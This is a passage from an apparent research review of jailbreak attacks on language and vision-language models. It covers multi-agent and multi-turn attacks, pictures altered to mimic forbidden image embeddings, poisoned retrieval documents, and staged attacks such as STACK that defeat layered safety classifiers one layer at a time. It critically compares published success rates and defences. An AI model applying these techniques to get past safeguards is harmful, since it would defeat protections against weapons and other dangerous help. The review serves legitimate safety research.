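The researchers then built a new attack, CrescendoX, from Crescendo's prompt generation and X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They compared it with both attacks on 21 models, using controlled budgets. CrescendoX had the highest ASR on 19 models and averaged 71% across all 21, while Crescendo averaged 55% and X-Teaming 51%. It also succeeded on at least 79% of requests after the researchers added any of three defences to two older models.

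The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on which plain Crescendo did slightly better. On Gemini 3 Pro, CrescendoX led by a single request. The only judge of success in this test was the same five-point judge whose scores guided the revisions, so some of the gain may have come from satisfying the judge rather than from more harmful answers.

CrescendoX improved on X-Teaming with fewer roles, since it has no pool of plans. Its advantage over Crescendo shows that adding a second skill can help, in this case repairing failed messages and deciding when to retry, but not that each skill needs its own agent. One model could write the messages, score the replies and revise its own failures in turn, and X-Teaming already uses the same model to attack and to optimise.

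### Agents that choose or design the attack

An attacker can also combine techniques by giving one agent a set of tools. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent seven tools that each rewrite a harmful request in a different way. The agent could apply a tool, send the result to the target, read the reply and choose again, for up to 20 steps. The targets were three models running inside Claude Code or Codex, two products that let a model edit files and run programs.

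No single tool worked against every combination of model and product, and some did worse than a plain request. On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, one of the models in Claude Code carried out 72.5% of the harmful tasks when the researchers simply asked. It carried out 63.6% when they added a machine-optimised string of text to the request, and 61.8% when they used a string from a related method. The tools had developed these strings on other models, and the researchers suggest that the strings looked more suspicious to the target than the plain request did.

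Letting the agent choose among the tools was not enough to solve the problem. Without guidance, the agent did worse than the best single tool in five of the eight settings the researchers tested. In one of those five, it scored 34.3 on AgentHarm, which grades how much of a harmful task an agent completes, while the best tool scored 67.9. Even with several tools and up to 20 steps, the agent also scored lower than the plain request sent once, which scored 47.7.

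The agent improved once the researchers gave it written guidance on which tools to use and when. They produced this guidance by testing each tool on practice tasks, studying the agent's successes and failures, and keeping only revisions that improved its results on a separate set of tasks. With the guidance, the agent matched or beat the best single tool in every setting they tested. In the AgentHarm example, its score rose from 34.3 to 74.3. The agent also used fewer tools per task.

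Most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which tools worked on that target. In one test, the guided agent had an attack success rate of 93.2%. When the researchers left the results of the individual tool tests out of the guidance, the rate fell to 76.9%, about the same as with no guidance. The count of tools per task doesn't include this earlier testing, and trying seven tools on 80 practice tasks takes 560 trials before the attack begins. The attacker can reuse the results in many attacks, and guidance developed for Claude Code still helped against the same model in Codex.

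*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) went further and had a language model design the whole attack. In each generation, GPT-5 wrote several attack programs, tested them on a small sample and kept the best as a basis for the next. Within six generations, the programs reached an attack success rate of 96–100% on HarmBench against three small open models. The same attacks scored 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85 on StrongREJECT, a finer measure of how far an answer serves the harmful request. The two scales are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that many of the answers counted as successful were of limited use.

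Five people checked 200 replies, and their ratings support the same conclusion. About 91% of the replies that the HarmBench judge counted as successes were harmful according to most of the five. But the judge also counted as successes a quarter of the replies that they considered harmless.

Yuan and colleagues report that their programs beat X-Teaming against most commercial models, for example by 88% to 75.5% on GPT-5.2. However, they copied X-Teaming's results from other work instead of rerunning it, so the comparison doesn't control for effort. The search also needed a good starting point. When the researchers removed the stronger of its two starting attacks, it made no progress after the second generation. They describe some of the resulting strategies as emergent, but one set of runs used two familiar techniques in all ten generations and a third technique in eight of them. Much of what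 the search found was a better arrangement of known parts, as with CrescendoX.

### When tools help and when they get in the way

Giving the target tools can also change the result. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) put three multi-turn attacks under one supervising agent and tested them against Llama-3.1-8B on 200 HarmBench requests. They then repeated the test with simulated tools available to the target.

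| Attack | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Successes lost | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 37 | 11 |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 32 | 42 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 64 | 23 |

The falls for Crescendo and X-Teaming are too large to be chance, but ActorAttack's net gain of ten requests could be. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. ActorAttack relies more on the roles it sets up at the start, and giving the target tools may make that scene more convincing. They didn't test either explanation separately. The rows also don't show which attack is strongest, because Crescendo was judged with a different prompt from the other two.

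Replacing X-Teaming's original control program with the supervising agent raised its success rate from 65% to 76% of requests. The agent could delete failed exchanges from the conversation the target saw, so an early refusal no longer influenced later replies. It did this before 36 of its 47 successes on requests where the original program had failed. This suggests that deletion mattered, though Dou and Yang would need to run the agent without deletion to be sure.

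The gain came from better control of the conversation and needed no additional specialist agent. It depends on the attacker being able to rewrite the conversation history. A monitor that kept its own record would still have the deleted refusals.

### How much of the team's lead survives

*MT-JailBench* allows a direct comparison between X-Teaming and Crescendo, which has one fixed strategy and no planner. Both use the same five-point judge, so a difference in judges can't explain a gap in their scores. When each attack had its original budget, X-Teaming led by an average of 20 points over the four targets, or 12 points when all three judges had to agree. When each had ten exchanges, X-Teaming lost its lead. It was 4 points behind on the five-point judge and 3 points behind when all three had to agree, though such small deficits may be chance.

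When X-Teaming had a large budget, requiring all three judges to agree lowered its success rate by 15 points and Crescendo's by 8. With ten exchanges, the same requirement lowered X-Teaming's rate by 9 points and Crescendo's by 10. A long search for high scores probably finds the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

The smaller budget may remove X-Teaming's main strength, because its planner is meant to provide new approaches after a failure, and an attack that can't restart never uses them. The test with up to 15 runs partly addresses this concern. X-Teaming had a new plan for each run and still gained no clear advantage over repetition. But both attacks in that test used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, so the result applies only to the planner, not to the whole team.

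A team of agents doesn't always have an advantage against targets that resist most attacks. With equal budgets, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%, a difference of about 11 requests. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached only 3%, while Crescendo reached 31%.

Even these comparisons don't fully equalise the effort each attack uses. Zhang, Wei and colleagues limited the number of exchanges with the target but not the number of tokens. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) similarly allows one attempt of at most five turns per request, and adjusts the single-message attacks to make roughly as many calls to the target. Neither method counts the messages that a team's members send one another. X-Teaming uses tokens for its planner and optimiser that Crescendo doesn't need, so a limit on total tokens would probably favour Crescendo further.

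On this evidence, nearly all of X-Teaming's reported lead over the simpler attack came from a larger search and a more lenient judge. The gain that remained under a controlled budget was CrescendoX's 16 points over Crescendo, which came from repairing messages and managing retries. No published comparison among these attacks gives a single agent those same abilities and as many tokens as a team, so these comparisons don't show whether dividing the work among agents adds anything more.

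## Combining embedding manipulation with misleading prompts

These attacks target vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The teams of agents that attack chatbots through text mostly divide up work that one language model could do in turn. Changing a picture's embedding is different from writing a misleading prompt because it takes an optimisation program that adjusts thousands of colour values, and skill with words doesn't help. Combining specialists should therefore be useful here if it is useful anywhere.

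### How one picture can stand in for another

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into an embedding. In many designs, the language model receives this embedding, not the picture. Such a model cannot distinguish between two pictures with the same embedding, however different they look to a person.

Suppose an attacker wants a harmless-looking picture *x* to stand in for a forbidden one whose embedding is *h*. The attacker looks for an *x* that makes the distance ‖*I*(*x*) − *h*‖ as small as possible, where *I* is the encoder. For each colour value in the picture, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the distance. A program makes all these changes at once, then repeats the process until the distance is close to zero. Even a small picture has about 150,000 colour values, while the embedding that summarises it usually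 has far fewer numbers, so very different pictures can have nearly the same embedding.

Text is harder to alter this way because words don't change in small steps. The attacker has to swap whole fragments and measure the effect each time, and the result often reads as nonsense.

The access an attacker needs depends on what the alteration is for. Matching an embedding takes only the image encoder, and many models use a public one. Changing how the language model responds takes the full weights (the numbers learned in training), because the attacker has to calculate backwards from the answer to the picture. An attacker who can only send queries has neither, and can either prepare a picture on a public model and hope it works on the target, or give up on altering embeddings and choose pictures for what they visibly show.

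### A harmless question and a disguised picture

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, built an attack that pairs an ordinary-looking picture with a vague question about its contents. The picture's embedding matches that of a picture of something forbidden, so the model answers the question as if it were about the forbidden thing. The attack gets past the model's safety training because that training dealt mainly with text, and the text in the attack is harmless.

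The attack needed access only to CLIP, a public image encoder. Shayegani and colleagues tested it on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, with eight kinds of prohibited content. The most successful pictures were made to match the embedding of an image that showed both an object and written words. They worked 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Pictures made to match the embedding of a written description worked less than 1% of the time on both models. CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, and the researchers suspect that a picture pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the model can interpret.

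Each average covers 800 answers but apparently only 16 different pictures, because the researchers repeated every pairing of picture and question 25 times. People judged the answers, which avoids the errors of automated judges. The main text says the judges were three volunteers, but an appendix says they were the authors.

The experiment didn't test the question or the picture alone. The vague question names no subject, so it could hardly have succeeded without the picture. A more useful comparison would have paired the same question with the original forbidden picture. The altered picture has nearly the same embedding, so the model would probably have treated the two pictures alike. If so, splitting the request gets past the model's refusal training, and the disguise matters only for a person or a separate filter that inspects the picture. Shayegani and colleagues report no test against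 such a filter, so their success rates are better evidence about the splitting than about the disguise.

The same image can also work with many prompts. In a another test, with 12 requests and two forbidden subjects, success rates on LLaVA ranged from 77% to 98%. An agent specialising in images could therefore finish its work before another agent began writing prompts, and the two would have little need to communicate.

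### A picture that encourages agreement

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, altered pictures to make the model more likely to respond agreeably to any request. The pictures don't imitate anything in particular, and preparing them requires access to the model's full weights. ChatGPT then rewrites the harmful request for up to five rounds, each time using the target's reply to work out why the last version failed. Ying and colleagues finish the picture first and then adjust only the text, although they describe the two parts as optimised together.

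Across 13 kinds of request, the attack succeeded on average 67.5% to 79.5% of the time on three open models, compared with 37–43% for plain requests. These averages are hard to interpret because plain requests already succeeded at least 80% of the time for five of the kinds, including legal and financial advice. On the other eight, plain requests succeeded on average 5–15% of the time, while the attack averaged 73% on LLaVA and 53% on each of the other two models.

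The researchers then removed the altered picture and the rewritten text in turn, testing three kinds of request on the open model MiniGPT-4. Removing either part lowered the ASR, and removing the rewritten text lowered it by up to 49.5 percentage points. That drop almost certainly came from one of the two kinds of request that usually failed when asked plainly. The full attack had succeeded 56–59% of the time on those, so the altered picture with the original wording would have succeeded only about 7–10% of the time, compared with 2–9% for plain requests.

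The rewritten text therefore seems to account for much of the attack's success, and the altered picture depended on it. The picture's own contribution is harder to judge. In a small test of ten requests about one subject, an unaltered picture of that subject, combined with the rewritten text, still succeeded 50% of the time. Anyone with a relevant photograph may therefore be able to achieve some of what the altered picture did.

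### Pictures made on one model and used on another

Developers of most leading commercial models don't release the weights, so an attacker has to prepare the picture on another model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works when the attacker prepares the picture on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B.

An earlier attack, UMK, optimises a picture and a string of text jointly. It succeeded on 97.8% of 315 requests against Qwen2-VL-7B, the model it was made for. On five other open models it averaged 20%, about half the 40.6% that plain requests achieved. Machine-optimised strings also sometimes did worse than plain requests against the agents in *RedEvoAgent*.

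Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, is designed to avoid such close dependence on one model. While optimising the picture, the program repeatedly moves, turns and resizes it, so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. It also accepts any output close in meaning to the intended reply, whereas earlier methods required exact words. The attack then uses a single picture and a fixed text instruction for every request. On the same five open models, UltraBreak averaged 71%.

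To gain this wider reach, the attacker gives up the disguise. The surviving patterns resemble letters and simple shapes, which Cui and colleagues think many models recognise because their developers train them to read text in pictures. A person would see at once that the picture was odd, whereas Shayegani and colleagues' pictures could look ordinary.

UltraBreak was much less effective against commercial models. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, it raised the average ASR on three small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) from 20% to 32%. Its ASR was 26% on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 24% and 30% respectively for plain requests. If the set had about 50 requests, as the rounded percentages suggest, the gain on GPT-5 was a single request.

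Cui and colleagues attribute these weak results to the difference in size between the models. In their tests, pictures generally worked better on other models when they were prepared on a larger model, and worse when the target was larger. But that comparison only used pictures prepared on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether using a much larger one would close the gap. Better safety training in the commercial models could also explain the weak results.

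### Whether the two parts add up

Two skills add up if the combined attack's gain over a plain request equals the sum of the gains from each part alone. Testing this requires four conditions: neither part, the picture alone, the text alone, and both. Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, ran all four on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their attack uses a single loop of up to five steps, which rewrites the request when a simulated filter would block it and edits any part of the picture that the model flags as unsafe. The edits blur, filter or recolour that part without aiming for a particular embedding.

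The table shows their results alongside Cui and colleagues' averages for four open models, none of which was used to prepare the picture. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Test | Neither | Picture only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noheria and Yao, SPA-VL harmful set | 10.6 | 14.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| Noheria and Yao, VLGuard | 18.8 | 17.9 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, SafeBench | 40.9 | not reported | 40.8 | 71.8 |
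| Cui and colleagues, AdvBench | 6.3 | not reported | 25.5 | 57.6 |

On the SPA-VL harmful set, editing the picture alone raised the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points, and editing the text alone raised it by about 39. Editing both raised it by 41.5 points, close to the sum of the separate gains, but editing the picture added very little. Compared with editing the text alone, editing both produced six more successes among 265 requests. It produced six fewer on a companion set of the same size and two fewer in 1,000 on VLGuard.

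The edits made the model less likely to flag a picture as unsafe. That may have helped the attack little, because Noheria and Yao had switched off Gemini's adjustable filters, which left fewer checks for an edited picture to get past. Blurring a dangerous object may also remove what would have made the answer harmful. The absolute rates are probably too high, since a model judged the answers under a rule that counted borderline ones as unsafe.

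In Cui and colleagues' tests, the picture mattered far more. Adding it to the text raised the ASR by 31 points on SafeBench and 32 on AdvBench. On one model, GLM-4.1V, the fixed instruction and the picture interacted. Plain SafeBench requests succeeded 46% of the time. The instruction without the picture cut this to 8%, perhaps because it looked suspicious, but the two together reached 66%. The tests had no picture-only condition, so we can't tell whether the picture would have done as well with a plain request.

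*VERA-V* (2025), which optimises picture and text jointly, also reports that pictures play a large role. A text-only attack did clearly worse than two picture-based ones, and the joint attack did better than all three. But the attacks differ in design, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the pictures or the text.

The researchers probably disagree about whether the text or the picture matters more because they concentrated on different parts of the attack. Ying and colleagues, and Noheria and Yao, rewrote the text in response to feedback, and in their tests the text contributed most. Cui and colleagues, who optimised the picture and kept the instruction fixed, found that the picture contributed most. None of these experiments tested all four conditions using both a picture altered to change its embedding and a prompt writer that responds to the target, so the case closest to a team of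 two specialists is still untested.

### Planted documents that must first be found

A similar combination can work entirely in text. Many assistants look up documents before they answer. The system turns the user's question into an embedding, fetches the documents with the nearest embeddings, and passes them to the model. An attacker who can add a document to the collection must make its embedding closer to the expected question than those of most legitimate documents, or the model will never receive it. The document must also mislead the model with false claims or redirect it with hidden instructions.

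The attack's chance of success is the chance that the system retrieves the document multiplied by the chance that the retrieved document misleads the model. If, hypothetically, the first is 80% and the second 50%, the attack works 40% of the time. If either is close to zero, the attack almost always fails, however high the other is. Removing either part would therefore ruin the attack, so the skills behind them look strongly complementary.

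That still wouldn't show a need for two agents. A document written plainly about the expected question will tend to be close to it in embedding space anyway, so one competent writer may be able to get the text retrieved and mislead the model without access to the encoder. The two goals can also conflict, because text tuned too closely to the search may read strangely and persuade less. A defender deciding whether to repair the search or the model needs more than a single attack success rate (ASR). They need to know how often the search retrieves the text and how often the text misleads the model once retrieved.

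Shayegani and colleagues' tests of prompt injection through pictures give some idea of the second rate, though they involved no document search. The researchers assumed that a disguised picture had already reached an innocent user's conversation. In three everyday writing tasks, the picture's hidden content appeared in LLaVA's answer 81% of the time and in LLaMA-Adapter V2's 42%. Hidden written instructions, which the model had to read and then act on, worked much less often. With the model's output left fairly random, four such instructions succeeded between 0% and 21% of the time on LLaVA. Planting content that influences an answer seems easier than planting instructions that the model will follow, at least in pictures and on models of that period.

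### Agents that adjust picture and text during an attack

No published system appears to have one agent altering embeddings and another writing prompts while the two adjust to each other during a live attack. The closest is the team of four agents in *JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025). A planner chooses tactics and decides what the picture and the text should each contribute. An attacker writes the message and a description from which an image generator makes the picture. A modifier compares the result with the plan and corrects it where the two differ. A verifier scores the target's reply for harm and relevance, then advises the attacker on the next turn.

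JPRO's agents respond to each other and to the target in real time, but its pictures work through what they visibly show. The researchers use embeddings to measure how far the picture and text have drifted from the plan and how much the attacks differ from one another.

JPRO succeeded on 6.5% of 2,000 requests against GPT-4o with one plan and one turn. Seven turns raised this to 22.5%, and five plans of seven turns each raised it to 61%. If the five plans had failed independently, they would have reached about 72%, so they seem to have tended to fail on the same requests. Seven plans of eight turns each added less than one percentage point.

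The verifier's advice accounted for part of the result. The team reached 50% without guidance on harm or relevance, and 62% with both. Zhou and colleagues also credit their multi-agent design for an average lead of 13 points over IDEATOR, the strongest earlier attack they tested. They gave the attacks the same assistant model, but that doesn't ensure the attacks made the same number of queries. GPT-4o was both the verifier and the main judge, the same weakness as in X-Teaming.

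*Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (2026) describes another team of agents, which does not manipulate embeddings and leaves the picture unaltered. A planning agent looks in an ordinary photograph for things that could lead to a harmful topic. An attack agent writes prompts about them, and an evaluation agent works out why an attempt failed and has the others repair the prompt or choose a new starting point. A shared memory carries successful and failed strategies from one photograph to the next.

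Other researchers give both jobs to a single attacker. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) trains one policy, a program that picks the next action, to choose combinations of picture and text strategies. The policy learns from the target's replies and a judging agent's scores. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), one model writes both the text and the request to an image generator. Its developers first improve the model's written instructions, then train its weights. These designs suggest that one agent can coordinate a picture with a prompt, though they don't show whether one agent or several works better with the same effort.

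The experiments of Shayegani and colleagues and of Ying and colleagues approximate a simple team in which one specialist hands a finished picture to another. This handover worked on open models of 2023 and 2024, but the experiments can't show whether continued feedback between the specialists would help. Feedback may add little where the attacker has the target's encoder, because the program can check the embedding without sending a query and the same picture works with many questions. It would matter more against a closed model, where the picture specialist has no embedding to measure and must rely on the target's replies. But UltraBreak's altered picture did worst on the strongest closed models, and JPRO's success with generated pictures doesn't show whether feedback would make altered pictures work there.

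### Checking picture and text together

Filters that check pictures and text separately are poorly suited to stopping an attack that splits a request between them. Zhou and colleagues tried checking the two together. For each of four tactics in JPRO's library, they set up a detector based on GPT-4o, which can read both, and told it what to look for.

On HarmBench, the detectors cut JPRO's success rate from 65.5% to 27.5% against GPT-4o and from 67% to 30.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates against two open models fell from 71.5% to 31.5% and from 74.5% to 34.5%. With the detectors in place, JPRO still succeeded 42% to 46% as often as it did without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that JPRO combines its tactics into new ones that the detectors don't recognise.

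The defenders knew the attacker's tactics in advance, but the attackers could try several plans over many turns for each request, so a detector that stopped most individual messages could still let an attack succeed eventually. The published rates also cover only attacks, and a detector that blocked many innocent pictures and questions would be of little use even if it did well against JPRO.

Whether such a detector would catch an embedding-altered picture probably depends on its encoder. If it uses a different encoder from the target, it may receive what looks like a harmless picture with a vague question, and reading the two together would reveal nothing. If it uses the same encoder, it receives the same forbidden embedding as the target. The picture would still look harmless to a person, but an embedding close enough to the forbidden one to mislead the target would also be close enough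 for the detector to recognise.

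## Layered safeguards and attacks that take them one layer at a time

Checking pictures and text together more than halved the success of Zhou and colleagues' attack but didn't stop it. Developers of leading chatbots use layered defences, and how well these work depends partly on what an attacker can learn from each refusal.

### What each refusal gives away

In a typical safeguard pipeline, the input classifier scores how harmful a message looks. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets a refusal and the model never receives the message. Otherwise the model either answers or refuses in its own words, and any answer goes to the output classifier. Some output classifiers score the finished answer, while streaming classifiers score it as the model writes and cut it off if the score gets too high.

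An attacker can often tell where the pipeline stopped a message. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) describe in *STACK* the signs they saw when they tested commercial services from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What the attacker sees | What stopped the attack | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate block | The input classifier | The message looked harmful, but the later stages are still unknown |
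| A refusal in the model's own words | The model | The message got past the input classifier |
| An answer that breaks off, or a block on the next message | A classifier on the output | The message got past the input classifier and the model |

This information lets the attacker solve one layer at a time. Without it, the attacker has to pass every layer in the same message, and the chances of passing independent layers multiply. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible disguises for each of three layers, and only one works on each. If every refusal shows which layer was responsible, the attacker can find the right disguise for the input classifier, keep it, and move on to the model and then the output classifier, which takes at most 300 tries in total. If all refusals look the same, the attacker has to get all three disguises right at once, which could take up to 100³, or a million, tries. These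 numbers only illustrate the principle, because real disguises interfere with one another and more than one may work.

### A staged attack on a test pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues work at the research organisation FAR.AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford. They built test pipelines around the open model Qwen3-14B, using six classifiers in turn to check both inputs and outputs. They set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries. That would annoy users too often for any commercial service, so the test favoured the defender.

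They first tried three ordinary attacks, none of which adapts to the pipeline. PAP, which had 40 tries at each request, rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. ReNeLLM, which had 200, rewrites the request and places it inside an innocent-looking task. The third, with 1,000 tries, was a version of Best-of-N, which resends a request with small random changes. The table gives their ASRs, in per cent, on ClearHarm, a set of requests about weapons for which any useful answer could cause severe harm. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for being both specific and convincing.

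| Classifier | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 42 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 64 | 100 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having several layers wasn't enough alone, because the WildGuard pipeline didn't stop any of ReNeLLM's requests. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general chat model that the researchers gave instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically to detect harmful content.

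The researchers then attacked the Gemma 2 pipeline with their own method, STACK, which finds a separate way past each component and combines them in a single message. It succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, where all three ordinary attacks had scored zero. The researchers ran four candidate attacks against the whole pipeline and 71% was the best result, so a typical candidate would do worse. In tests with other models and a broader set of requests, the lowest success rate was still above 30%.

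The 71% success rate was close to what the same messages achieved with the classifiers removed, so the classifiers gave almost no protection against them. PAP alone, however, had achieved 99% without classifiers. The material that STACK adds to get past the classifiers seems to interfere with the model's handling of the request, which left the defender with some protection.

STACK's 71% took more effort than PAP's 0%. STACK used PAP's 40 rewrites per request and also ran a long search that cost about $1,000 in computing time, not counting earlier trials. But repetition alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since Best-of-N also failed with 1,000 tries per request.

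McKenzie and colleagues also prepared an attack on a substitute pipeline that they controlled, built from a different model with simpler instructions. When they used the attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline, it succeeded on 33% of requests. It cost about $30 to prepare and sent the target only 40 messages per request, so monitors would have less to notice than during a long search. To save time, the researchers had picked the best disguises by trying them on the target's separate classifiers, which an outsider couldn't normally do, so an attacker without that access would probably succeed less often. They also concluded that this version wouldn't work against a streaming classifier.

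The general approach also worked on commercial systems, but the researchers had to change the methods and do some of the work by hand. Against Claude Opus 4, a single template got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model could rephrase them. The researchers also got harmful answers from GPT-5, though OpenAI's monitoring flagged the conversation afterwards and blocked later messages more readily. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

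In the work on Claude Opus 4, an automated search on its own failed against the input classifier, because the classifier blocked every attempt and gave no feedback on which changes were helping. The search worked only after people had found a partial way through. It also sent so many harmful messages that Anthropic would have closed the account if it hadn't approved the research beforehand.

### Hiding which layer refused

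McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which stage blocked a message. When a classifier flags a message, for example, the service can have the guarded model write the refusal. It can also run each message through every stage, even after an early flag, so that the timing of the refusal doesn't reveal the stage either. In their tests on GPT-5, OpenAI's service didn't name the component that had blocked a message, but the researchers could infer it from the pattern of responses to successive messages.

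These measures have drawbacks. Running every stage on a message that the service will refuse anyway uses computing time, and honest users lose a clue about how to rephrase a question. Hiding which stage refused a message also conflicts with streaming. If an answer breaks off halfway, the attacker knows that the message got past the input classifier and the model. To conceal this, the service would have to make every user wait until the output classifier had checked the whole answer.

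Uniform refusals also do little against an attack prepared on a substitute pipeline, where the attacker can see every component. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend keeping classifiers and closely related models private, including those that companies offer as separate moderation services. Training classifiers on private data, or from an unreleased model, should also make them less similar to any that an attacker can practise on.

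No published figure shows how much it helps to hide which layer refused a request. The difference between the 71% for an attacker who could see which layer refused and the 33% for the attack prepared elsewhere doesn't isolate this effect, because the two attacks also differed in how much they searched and in which model they practised on. Measuring the effect would require testing one attack on one pipeline, first with the source of each refusal visible and then with it hidden.

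### A staged attack doesn't need a team

STACK is a single procedure with specialised parts. One part rewrites requests persuasively, another searches for ways past the classifiers, and the researchers' program passes the results of each stage to the next. No group of agents plans the attack or divides up the work. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an attacker gains from attacking each layer separately, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs several agents to do so.

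A team of specialised agents might not save much time against a live pipeline. An agent targeting the output classifier can't learn anything until a message gets past the input classifier and the model, so the specialists would have to wait for one another. They could save time by working in parallel on a substitute pipeline, where the attacker can run each component separately.

Coordination could help more with the interference between disguises. STACK mostly improves each part in isolation, even if the result distracts the model. An orchestrator could instead look for parts that work well together, which might close some of the gap between 71% and 99%. But McKenzie and colleagues suggest building that goal into the search, which would require no extra agents.

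### Attacks designed for a particular defence

STACK succeeded where ordinary attacks had failed because its designers tailored it to the pipeline. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the same point about 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, placed no tight limit on computing power, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

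Some of the defences rely on careful instructions to the model. A fixed set of prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the adaptive search raised to 96%. The search also got past three of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

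The researchers' tests of MELON, a defence for agents that use tools, roughly indicate how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from material the agent read, not from the user. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% with full information.

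The attacks on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which most real attackers would not see. The score showed whether a change had helped, even when the detector still blocked the message. The automated search on Claude Opus 4 stalled because it lacked this information. The high success rates against detectors therefore depend partly on the researchers giving the attacker these scores.

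Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, but they also say in general terms that their attacks got through combined guardrails. That agrees with STACK, which is better evidence on layers because it measured and compared attacks on a complete pipeline.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of defences and tasks, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result reflects the combined efforts of hundreds of attackers with different ideas, so it doesn't show how one person compares with the automated search or whether coordination would have helped the group.

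### A team of modules against a safety prompt

In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a coordinated attack. Their attacker consists of specialised modules that all run on one language model. One module plans several turns ahead, and another keeps a written record of the conversation's progress. After each run, a third adds successful tactics to a shared library and notes those that failed. If a conversation fails, a fourth picks an earlier turn where the target was still cooperating and resumes from there.

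The targets were eight open models and GPT-5.5. Each had a safety prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to refuse common kinds of harmful request. This simple protection reduced the average success rate of GALA, an earlier attack that also plans over several turns, from 89.6% to 60.8%.

With the safety prompt in place, ATTCK-R averaged 70.6%, while X-Teaming, the team of four agents, averaged 67.2% in the researchers' own reproduction. ATTCK-R used about 53,000 tokens per conversation, roughly two-thirds more than X-Teaming and GALA, which each used about 32,000. It also used the most tokens per successful attack. Because ATTCK-R used more tokens, its lead of about three points over X-Teaming doesn't show that its additional modules would give it an advantage with the same number of tokens.

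On GPT-5.5, the newest target, ATTCK-R succeeded on 61% of requests from one benchmark and 60% from another, compared with 55% and 58% for GALA. The researchers estimate that errors by the judging model could shift a success rate by about 2.5 points. The two-point gap on GPT-5.5 and a one-point lead over X-Teaming on one of the open models are both smaller than that, although the researchers say that all the gaps they report are larger. The model that judged the results also guided the attack, as in X-Teaming.

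Tests that added the modules separately suggest that the library of tactics raised the success rate most, while resuming from an earlier turn mainly saved time. As with the written guidance in *RedEvoAgent*, the gain came from remembering earlier attempts, which a single agent can also do.

The researchers also had trouble finding models that would carry out attacks. As the attacker, Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16–21% of the goals against three targets, and refused or stopped partway on the rest. Only Qwen-3 models complied consistently. An attacker who wants agents with varied skills may therefore have few models to choose from, or may first have to remove the models' safety training.

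A safety prompt is one layer of defence, and it runs inside the model that the attacker is trying to persuade. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues limit their claims to this setting and leave open the question of defences with several layers. With several layers, ATTCK-R's modules would also need to get past separate classifiers, which might block messages that the model would accept.

### Anthropic's classifiers under sustained attack

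The most extensive published tests of layered safeguards come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and a streaming output classifier on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The classifiers' main purpose was to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

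They measured failure by the universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They chose it because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make such a weapon, and couldn't easily spot a wrong one. A universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than a single harmful answer, so a system can leak some dangerous information and still have no known universal jailbreak.

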